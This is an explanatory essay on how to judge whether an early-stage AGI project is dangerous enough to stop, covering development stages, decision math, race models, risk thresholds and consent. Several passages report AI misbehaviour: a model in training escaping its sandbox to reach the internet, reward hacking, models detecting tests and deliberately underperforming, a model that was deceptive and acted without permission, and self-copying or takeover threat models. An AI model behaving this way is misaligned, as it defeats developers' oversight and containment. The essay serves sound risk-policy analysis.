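# How to judge whether an early-stage AGI project is dangerous enough to stop

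## The question and the stages of an AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. An AGI project is an organised effort by a company, state or research group to build such a system or a more capable one. Some researchers, including some who work on these projects, think that one of them could end in mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Anyone with this worry about a particular project must decide whether it is dangerous enough to stop, which is difficult mostly because of timing. Stopping is easy in the first months, when little money has been spent and there is no working system that anyone could steal or that could get out of control. But there is also almost nothing to test, so the case for stopping rests on argument. Tests become more informative as the system develops, but by the time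 they would convince a sceptic, someone may have stolen a copy or the system may have copied itself. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) warn in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an AGI could start further agents on other machines, and that these might keep running after the original is shut down.

Around 2010, the question applied to small research groups, and critics argued with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about whether his project could be dangerous at all. By late 2026, it applied to the largest developers too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were holding back training runs for safety reasons.

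The early stage of a project is the period before its system has the abilities that would make it dangerous. It runs from the first design through training and internal tests. The people working on the project can't be sure when this stage ends, because they learn of a new ability only after the system has it. Everitt and colleagues argue for worrying this early by pointing out that a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings even where an earthquake is fairly unlikely, because the loss would be so large. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, since cities can use records of past earthquakes and no such records exist for AGI.

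### How developers build a system

Modern AI models acquire their abilities through training rather than having them written by hand. Developers set up a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, many of them the "weights" of its connections, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the network does well on its examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the usual order of work. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text or other data from an enormous number of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the procedure rewards it for completing them, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. During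 training, developers can save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that they can test while training continues.

None of this guarantees alignment, which is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. A developer may want a helpful and accurate assistant, while pretraining favours good guesses at the next word. Bengio and colleagues point out that these aims only partly match. Much of the argument about stopping early is over how far they will differ in a system that doesn't exist yet.

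From first idea to public product a project passes through roughly seven stages. They overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

| Stage | What exists | Evidence an assessor could use | What could already go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Plans, papers, a team | Arguments about the plan; the team's record | Very little directly |
| Small prototypes | Weak models | Their behaviour; trends from one size to the next | Little harm; false comfort from good results |
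| Planned training run | A budget, chips, a choice of data | Forecasts of abilities; the state of the safeguards | A commitment that is expensive to reverse |
| Pretraining | Checkpoints of a growing model | Prediction error; tests of checkpoints | Theft of the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | A model that acts, often with software tools | Records of its actions; tests for cheating and for dangerous abilities | Learned cheating; escape from the training environment |
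| Internal use | A model at work for the developer's staff | Logs of real tasks; staff reports | Misuse by insiders; sabotage; theft |
| Release | A product with outside users | Independent tests; incidents | Misuse on a large scale; no recall of weights that anyone can download |

### From the design to the decision to train

A design is the weakest evidence of all. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues doubted that even a complete blueprint of an AGI would make its behaviour easy to predict, since both the design and the behaviour could be extremely complex. Current development methods, if anything, strengthen that doubt. A design document for a present-day model largely describes how it will be trained, including the data and rewards it will get, but most of what an assessor would like to know depends on what the model learns from them.

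Once a project has a prototype, an assessor can observe its behaviour. They can test whether a small model cheats at a task and compare it with a slightly larger one, but they can't be sure the pattern will hold in a model a hundred times the size. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

The plan for a large run deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is the last point at which there is no powerful model to steal. It is also when developers commit large sums. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Some of the choices made at this point also affect safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which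 filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. The post urges developers to forecast a model's abilities before they train it, and not to build one that their safeguards cannot handle.

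### Training and internal use

During pretraining, developers can precisely measure a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for this error, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises. GPT-3.5, with an error of about 0.99 on the company's main test set, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI saw what it regards as transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at errors below 0.8. Pachocki said nobody could have predicted these abilities from the error alone. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them. These are one company's figures on its own test set, but they fit the wider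 complaint that abilities are hard to predict. An assessor can use the error to track how far training has gone, but still has to test each checkpoint to find out what the model can do.

A model can cause harm from this stage on, before any customer uses it. METR names three routes: outsiders steal the weights, employees secretly misuse the model, or the model pursues goals that nobody intended. When METR wrote, most developers' safety policies centred on testing before public release, but such testing does little about any of these routes. It suits products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. METR would rather treat powerful models like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before anyone uses them.

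METR adds that training is much harder to reverse than deployment. A developer can end the misuse of a public service by withdrawing it, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use. If it halts training, it still has the weights, which someone may try to steal. The developer could delete them, so the argument is strongest where security is weak and the weights may already have been stolen.

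Reinforcement learning brings a different kind of risk because the model takes actions. Developers often give it software tools and let it work inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. Models in this stage often learn reward hacking, which means collecting the reward in an unintended and sometimes risky way. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists OpenAI's proposed remedies, including penalties for models that exploit their test environment. OpenAI also wants developers to use checkpoints from current training runs to attack the sandboxes, so that staff find the weaknesses first.

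On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was still in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The episode is evidence that a model can get past its containment before its training is complete, but it does not establish that the model would have done serious harm outside. OpenAI treats alignment as less certain during training than later. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company therefore relies on sandboxes and monitoring in that phase, and that it now thinks frontier models should train with no live connection to the internet.

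Internal use widens the model's access again. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the company's Slack messages, its code, parts of its internal infrastructure and more of the internet. The evidence also improves, because the model now does real work and leaves records of it. Hardly any of this evidence reaches outsiders. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but that much of this stays undisclosed. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. So an outside assessor may see the published plans and the released product reasonably well, but may see little of the stages between them, when stopping could still prevent a dangerous release.

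### Delay, conditional pause, permanent end

To stop a project is to halt its next step, and people who call for it can mean quite different things.

A delay moves the step to a later date. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted this. A conditional pause lasts until the developer has met some requirement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run until smaller runs had given it more evidence about the models' alignment and its own safeguards. A delay can become a conditional pause. Amodei said that Anthropic's start could slip past January if the safeguards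 had not improved enough by then, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

A permanent end means that the developer gives up the step for good, but the project can continue if that step was only a release. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission. The company kept the underlying base model and hopes to train it further, according to the *Wall Street Journal* passages quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

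These distinctions affect how much evidence a critic needs. A few worrying test results might justify a six-week delay, but ending a project permanently would take a much stronger case. Critics who say only "stop" make it easy for the developer to respond as if they had asked for the project to end permanently.

### False alarm and missed danger

Whoever decides can make a mistake by stopping a project that would have done no harm (a false alarm) or by letting a harmful one continue (a missed danger).

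A false alarm wastes money and time, and it postpones whatever good the system would have done in medicine or research. The developer can also fall behind its competitors. Mathur relays Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart; for a company three months ahead, it is about half the lead. If the company that gains the lead is less careful, a false alarm about one project may raise the overall danger. A false alarm also makes people listen less closely to critics' next warning.

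Missing a real danger could do far more harm than stopping a safe project, and if the harm is a catastrophe, it cannot be corrected afterwards. False alarms are also harder to learn from, because nobody can observe what a halted project would have done. The developer will say it was harmless, the critics will say they prevented a disaster, and usually neither can ever prove it. A missed danger may become clear, but only after it is too late to act. Track records, the ordinary way of finding out whose judgement to trust, therefore build up slowly in this field.

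Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues are writing for policymakers about the whole range of AI risks, including fraud and job losses, and they recommend no particular policy, but the dilemma applies in much the same way to a single project. Stopping a project early may even target the wrong thing, for example by halting pretraining when the danger would have come from the rewards in RL.

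Waiting often produces some better evidence, but not reliably, which makes the dilemma harder. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, and that in experiments some have done worse on evaluations than they could have. Later tests may therefore mislead in a way that early tests on weaker models did not. Waiting is also a problem for governments because capabilities improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years.

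A conditional pause is a partial solution because it delays the risky step while smaller steps provide information. OpenAI's smaller training runs served this purpose. Such runs can't resolve every uncertainty, since a small run may not reveal what a large one will do, and the company that runs them also interprets the results and wants to continue.

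## How much risk justifies stopping a project

Showing that a project is dangerous is only part of the case for stopping it. Other developers may build much the same system anyway, and stopping has downsides too. One way to decide is to compare the expected losses from stopping and continuing, weighting each possible loss by its probability.

### The stopping rule

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, from any source, if the project continues, and let q be the probability over the same period if it stops. L is the loss from a catastrophe. C is the loss from stopping, which includes both the money wasted and the benefits that the world would get late or never. L and C have to be in the same units, such as money or lives.

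If the project continues, the expected loss is pL. If it stops, the expected loss is qL plus C, which the world pays whatever happens. Stopping is therefore better when

pL > qL + C, or (p − q)L > C.

Dividing by L gives p − q > C/L, so the reduction in risk has to be larger than the cost of stopping as a share of the loss.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4% if a project continues and 3% if it stops, and stopping causes a loss equal to 0.5% of the loss from a catastrophe. Stopping lowers the risk by one percentage point, twice the reduction needed to justify it. The total expected loss is 4% of the loss from a catastrophe if the project continues and 3.5% if it stops. If the risk after stopping were 3.8% instead, stopping would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. The total expected loss would then be 4% if the project continues and 4.3% if it stops, so the project should continue. The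 risk from continuing is 4% in both cases, so a critic who shows only that this risk is 4% hasn't yet shown that the project should stop.

A modest disagreement about other developers is enough to move q from 3% to 3.8%. If only the first AGI matters and a rival's would carry the same 4% risk as this project's, then q is 3% if a rival has a 75% chance of building one after this project stops, and 3.8% if that chance is 95%. If the rival is careless and its system would carry a 6% risk, even a 75% chance makes q 4.5%, and stopping the more careful project increases the danger.

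This example sets the harm from stopping at 0.5% of L, which is 40 million deaths if L is the death of all eight billion people alive. A delay of a few weeks can hardly do that much harm, though giving up AGI for good might, if AGI would have cured major diseases. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent will set L far higher, and for them almost any real reduction in risk justifies a short delay. Whether to give up AGI for good is harder for them to judge, because those generations would lose its benefits too. People may therefore disagree about stopping a project even if they agree on all the probabilities.

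People deciding whether to stop a project rarely agree on the probabilities, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate p, the probability of catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that put the risk of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper also runs a case with 25% at full speed, and it presents all of these figures as inputs to a scenario, not as estimates. The figures compare two ways of running a whole industry, not one project with and without a halt. But anyone who believed in a gap of 35 points would accept almost any cost to close it, while someone who thinks p is 0.1% would reject a cost of 0.5% of L, the loss from a catastrophe, even if stopping removed the risk entirely.

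### What a short delay can buy

Delaying a project sacrifices less than ending it permanently, and it gives an assessor time to learn more. In the earlier case, p was 4%, q was 3.8% and stopping looked like a mistake. That 4% could be an average over two possibilities: a 20% chance that the design has a serious flaw, which would make the risk 16%, and an 80% chance that it is sound, with a risk of 1%. If rivals use other designs, q stays at 3.8% either way.

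A test that always found the flaw would let the developer stop a flawed project, at an expected loss of 4.3% of L, and continue a sound one, at 1%. The average expected loss would be 1.66% of L, compared with 4% for continuing without the test. On these numbers, a delay to run the test would be worthwhile even if it added 2.3% of L to the expected loss, more than four times what stopping for good is assumed to add. Real tests are less accurate. If the test misses half of all flawed designs and wrongly flags one sound design in ten, the expected loss is about 3.1% of L, so the delay would still be worthwhile if it added less than about 0.9% of L.

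The test is worth much less if rivals use the same methods. Suppose that their projects would share any flaw in this one, and that q is 95% of p whether the design is flawed or sound. Even the perfect test is then worth only 0.06% of L, because the developer that finds the flaw can do little except stop while someone else builds the same thing. The test becomes valuable again if its result convinces the rivals to stop too. That is a good reason to publish alarming results and to prefer tests that a sceptical competitor would accept.

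When the two sides of the rule are nearly equal, waiting is usually the better choice, because a developer can resume a paused project but can't undo a catastrophe. This argument is weaker where stopping is also hard to undo, for example if the staff would leave or a rival would take a lasting lead. Irreversible risks also add up with repetition. A 1% chance of catastrophe may seem bearable for one model, but ten such models in a row carry a risk of about 9.6%.

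Extra time makes a project safer only if it produces safety research that works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, which grows every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model. A pause suspends only the second danger, because the existing model remains in use. Going more slowly can increase the total risk, since developers take the same steps but spend more months at each level.

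The productivity of safety research is the main unknown in Gan's model. In his scenario, the regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe at around 1% a month. Without further protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes at least 17.2 months, even if a company devotes all its computing power to it. Development can last up to 30 months, which is the 18 months it would take at full speed plus the 12 a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the risk within the limit and still meet the deadline. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way.

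Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He may be right, but a critic should ask what the developer will do with the time and how anyone would know whether it had worked.

### How rivals change the risk

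So far q has depended on whether a rival builds the system and how dangerous the rival's version is. But a halt may also change how careful the remaining developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

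Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. The calculation is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

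s = µ/(en),

and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

The paper also works out the risk when each team knows its own capability and when all teams know everyone's. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
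|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every case, and so do extra teams at this value of µ. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing. When everyone knows everything, the leading team's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes fewer precautions when its lead is small.

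In the model, removing a team can reduce the danger even though someone always builds the system, because the remaining teams have less reason to skimp on safety. This partly answers the common objection that someone else will build the system anyway. With e = 1 and no information, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, and going from three to two lowers it from 67% to 50%.

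The model's results should not count for too much in any real decision. Its teams start out alike, so it cannot show what happens when an unusually careful team leaves. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams lowers the risk in the model, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. The model is useful for showing which way certain pressures work, but its percentages are not forecasts.

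Applying the stopping rule to one developer at a time creates another difficulty when there are rivals. Suppose there are three developers, and any one of them stopping alone would lower the overall risk from 4% to 3.8%, with a loss equal to 0.5% of L. Under the rule, each should continue. But suppose the risk would fall to 1% if all three stopped. Together they would remove three percentage points of risk for a loss of 1.5% of L, which is clearly worth it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that if companies count their competitors' expected behaviour as part of the background risk, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A developer that cites its rivals as a reason to continue should therefore also say what it would do if they agreed to stop.

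### The dispute over a full pause

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei, in an essay of 30 November 2026, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His worry about authoritarian states is an argument that q is high, the benefits belong in C, and his belief that AI can be built safely is a claim that p can be low.

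He wants to slow down, and Anthropic's delayed training run is a small step in that direction. The essay also calls for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes this kind of "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a given level of ability arrive.

Critics who want him to go further reply that he asserts AI can be built safely without explaining why he believes it, or how Anthropic would discover in time that it was wrong. They think the American lead over China is larger than he allows, and they note that he supports other ways of holding Chinese developers back, such as limits on chip exports. They also object that his argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that those states do not join, and they want him to say whether he would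 favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the disagreement is mainly about diplomacy. Otherwise, he thinks the benefits outweigh the remaining risk even without a race, and he should defend that view openly.

Most of the evidence from late 2026 supports Amodei's doubts that a full pause is feasible. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts how governments received Amodei's milder proposal in September. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. However, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for pacing. Feasibility also depends partly on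 what people like Amodei say about it, since he runs one of the few companies that would have to agree to a pause.

Whether a country would lose its lead by pausing depends heavily on how long it pauses. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. By those figures, the leader could pause for several months without losing its position, but not indefinitely. An argument against one country pausing indefinitely is therefore a poor argument against a three-month delay. None of this evidence shows that a pause by everyone would be undesirable.

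### The precautionary principle

The stopping rule requires estimates of p and q. When C is 0.5% of L, an error of half a percentage point can reverse the decision, and nobody can estimate the risk from AGI that precisely. The precautionary principle is an attempt to decide without such estimates.

The moderate form of the precautionary principle holds that a threat of serious or irreversible damage can justify protective measures before the science is settled. Few people in this debate reject that, and it is consistent with the stopping rule, which also allows action on a small probability. The strong form forbids any step that could cause a catastrophe until someone has shown that the step is safe. Only p matters under this form, so a project with a 4% risk has to stop whether q is 3% or 3.8%.

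The strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance when stopping is also dangerous. If a careful developer's withdrawal leaves the field to a careless one, both stopping and continuing could end in catastrophe, so the principle forbids both. It also ignores the harm that caution can do. Critics of American nuclear policy argue that regulators tightened the rules until new power plants became uneconomical, and that this probably slowed the country's growth. Supporters of precaution can answer that the country coped comfortably with that loss, while extinction would be permanent.

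Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with the size and irreversibility of the harm. As a reasonable middle position, an assessor could apply the stopping rule with an estimate of p − q toward the high end of its plausible range, and use a wider margin for extinction than for a large financial loss. The assessor could then still consider evidence about rivals, which the strong form excludes.

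### Compton's limit

Another alternative is to set a fixed limit in advance on how much risk is acceptable, so that nobody has to weigh harms against benefits in each case. The most famous limit on the risk of a global catastrophe comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to a much-repeated story, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have refused to go on if the chance had been more than three in a million.

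The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a magazine feature that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the first test. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces her paragraph, which puts the limit at approximately three in one million and the calculated figure slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes the same interview but gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Buck's paragraph is the better evidence for the wording, but it establishes only what she wrote. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* says that Compton "allegedly" told her the odds.

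Other testimony makes it doubtful that the project ever used such a limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that the calculations had found ignition "incredibly impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the test. A calculation that rules something out on physical grounds does not normally produce odds of three in a million. The number may have been Compton's or Buck's way of expressing great confidence.

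Buck quotes Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If she quoted him correctly, he was prepared to lose a race to the most feared opponent of his time. Anyone who cites his limit today without this willingness to lose, which Amodei rejects, leaves out part of Compton's position.

The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. The limit is still about 13,000 times lower than the 4% in the worked example.

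### Limits in industry and proposals for AI

Regulators of dangerous industries have set numerical limits on risk for decades. Koessler and colleagues collect many of them, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds the American limit on reactor meltdowns. The last row below is an example from the AI Futures Project, reported by Gan.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
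| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear power | Large core meltdown | Less than 1 in 10,000 years |
| Dutch nuclear power | Accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| AI, example only | Existential catastrophe | 1% per company per month |

A cap of 1% a month on AI risk is far looser than an ordinary safety standard. It comes to about 11% over a year, more than 1,000 times the annual risk of death that British regulators consider unacceptable for a single person. The AI Futures Project does not claim that society would freely choose this level. Its worked example starts from a 75% risk at full speed, so the cap would be a large improvement on what it expects otherwise.

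Applying an industrial limit to AI would not work well either. Under the Dutch rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Extended to the death of eight billion people, the rule would allow a probability of about 1.6 in 100 billion trillion per year, which no test could demonstrate. Existing limits also vary by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other regulators, and only a few, notably in shipping, worked them out by comparing costs and benefits.

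Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The same arrangement could suit AGI projects. No benefit would justify a project whose p was above the upper limit, and below it developers would still have to take precautions that require little money or time, including short delays. Critics say that "reasonably practicable" is vague, and a developer racing its competitors may decide that very few precautions are practicable.

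Koessler and colleagues want AI developers, or preferably regulators, to set risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a given harm is allowed to be. They do not think anyone can estimate AI risks well enough for these thresholds to decide a case alone. For now, they would use them to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. For example, a regulator might first decide how much extra risk of a biological attack is tolerable. Analysts would then trace the ways a model could contribute to an attack and estimate how capable it would have to be to exceed that limit. Testers can measure that capability more reliably than the risk itself.

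Deciding the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to declare a risk acceptable after spending a billion dollars on a model. But it gives the company a motive to produce low risk estimates, so Koessler and colleagues suggest outside checks and different assessors for each step that leads to a harm.

Later work has made the proposal more specific but has not settled the numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends expected harm as the common measure for misuse, so that regulators can compare companies, and uses a different approach for AI that automates AI research. It cites laws in California and New York that require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than a billion dollars in damage. That definition sets the size of the harm but not its acceptable probability. *Open Problems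 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to choose an acceptable level of risk as unsolved.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a careful assessor concludes that stopping a project could do anything from raising the risk by 0.5 percentage points to lowering it by 3, and that stopping is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.5 points. Neither the project's critics nor its developer can prove their case with evidence this poor. Whichever side has to do so will lose, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof.

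There are good moral reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer creates the risk and expects to profit from it, while the harm would fall mostly on other people. It also has most of the relevant information, and a rule that made outsiders prove the danger would reward it for keeping that information secret. Nuclear regulators already require a reactor's designer to show that meltdowns will be rare enough. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for developers of the most capable AI systems to provide extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building them.

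The main objection to requiring a full safety argument is that nobody can yet make one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concedes that gaps in scientific understanding make such an argument impossible for models much more advanced than those of 2025. The requirement would therefore amount to an indefinite ban on those models, and if only one country imposed it, work might move to countries that had not. Supporters can accept the ban and say that developers should wait until they understand what they are building. The risk that work would move is a reason to want the same rule everywhere, but it does not show that developers may proceed without that understanding.

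The burden of proof can reasonably vary with the step being considered. An outside critic should at least describe a plausible way the project could lead to a catastrophe, since otherwise anyone could halt any project by expressing alarm. The developer should then have to answer with evidence, and a training run that will produce a much stronger model should require more evidence than a small experiment. A critic who demands that the project end permanently has a heavier burden, because a permanent end rules out everything the developer might learn later.

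### Whether people must consent

A company may not have the right to proceed with a project even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. A surgeon may operate on a patient who accepts a 4% risk of death, but not on one who refuses, however good the odds. Koessler and colleagues list consent among the established tests of whether a risk is acceptable. AGI projects fail this test in any ordinary sense of consent, because the people at risk include nearly everyone alive and almost none of them have agreed.

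Consent also gives us reason to question how the stopping rule treats rivals. When q is close to p, the rule excuses a developer because someone else would impose the same danger. People rarely accept that excuse elsewhere. A company that poisons a river is still to blame even if another company would have done it. The excuse has some force if the developer makes the outcome safer than it would otherwise be, but the developer must show that it does, and having competitors is not enough to show this.

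It is impossible to get consent from each of eight billion people. If everyone had a veto, one person could block any project or any pause, and people with fatal diseases might have strong reasons to refuse a delay. The only practical substitute is some kind of collective decision. Aguirre argues that a step this momentous should be decided by humanity as a whole, not by companies and nations in a race. He also says that large majorities of the public want slower and more careful development. Opinion polls are evidence about what the public wants, but they don't authorise anyone to accept a particular level of risk, and neither does the absence of a law against it.

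Existing institutions could at least give the public a say in how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in 1983. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that a public process, rather than engineers or companies, must determine acceptable failure rates for AI systems in high-risk uses. According to the paper, no major jurisdiction had set such rates as of April 2026.

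## Judging a project from its design

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel described his plans for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and several readers replied that he might kill everyone. Many of his critics were close to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of AGI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute had helped fund OpenCog's start in 2008, and Goertzel had been its director of research. The dispute continued, with long breaks, for fifteen years, and it shows how much progress two informed sides can make when they have little more than a design to argue about.

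### The plan for an AGI toddler

Goertzel wanted to build an "AGI toddler", a program with roughly the abilities of a small child that would live in a virtual world or control a robot. His team would teach it, study it and then build more capable systems from it. Programmers had implemented perhaps 40% of the design, which filled a 900-page book. He thought 33 people could finish the toddler in about five years for $25 million, though he said it might take eight. The toddler would start with values he summed up as "growth, choice and joy", and with more specific principles about how to treat people. The team would then watch it and adapt.

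One reader was glad that Goertzel lacked the money, because nobody had solved the problem of "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AGI that reliably respects human interests. Another told him that developers had to get the first AGI exactly right or lose the future. Goertzel asked for a rigorous argument and got links to two blog posts, but found no such argument in either. At the end of the month he wrote a longer answer.

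### The Scary Idea

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, used that name for the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Since he could not find the argument written down anywhere, he pieced it together himself. It has four premises:

1. The developers go ahead without a design that they can prove safe.
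2. Their AGI goes through a "hard takeoff". Past a certain level of intelligence it rapidly improves itself, and people have little hope of stopping it.
3. Very few of all possible minds care about people, so a mind that nobody has proved friendly is probably one of the others.
4. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy is not good enough. An AGI that valued happiness but had no concept of freedom might keep everyone contentedly drugged.

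The fourth premise is a response to the objection that developers will try to make their system kind. If values are fragile, an attempt that nearly succeeds could still end in disaster. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he doubted most of them.

He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual, which would give people time to react. He also thought human values were robust, since they have changed over the centuries and already take many forms. He objected to the third premise on the grounds that nobody was proposing to pick a mind at random. OpenCog's developers would give their system a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, then raise it among people.

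Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rest on assumptions about physics that might be wrong, and nobody knows how to define "safe" as a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any general intelligence running on a realistic amount of computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. His own GOLEM design would be easier to prove safe but would need far too much computing power. He was still skeptical in May 2024, when he called provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept" in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*.

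Goertzel proposed instead that developers first build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. They would use the results to work towards a theory of how intelligence and ethics develop in machines. Humanity would then decide collectively whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. Goertzel admitted that malicious people might steal the early systems or hurry to build something superhuman from them.

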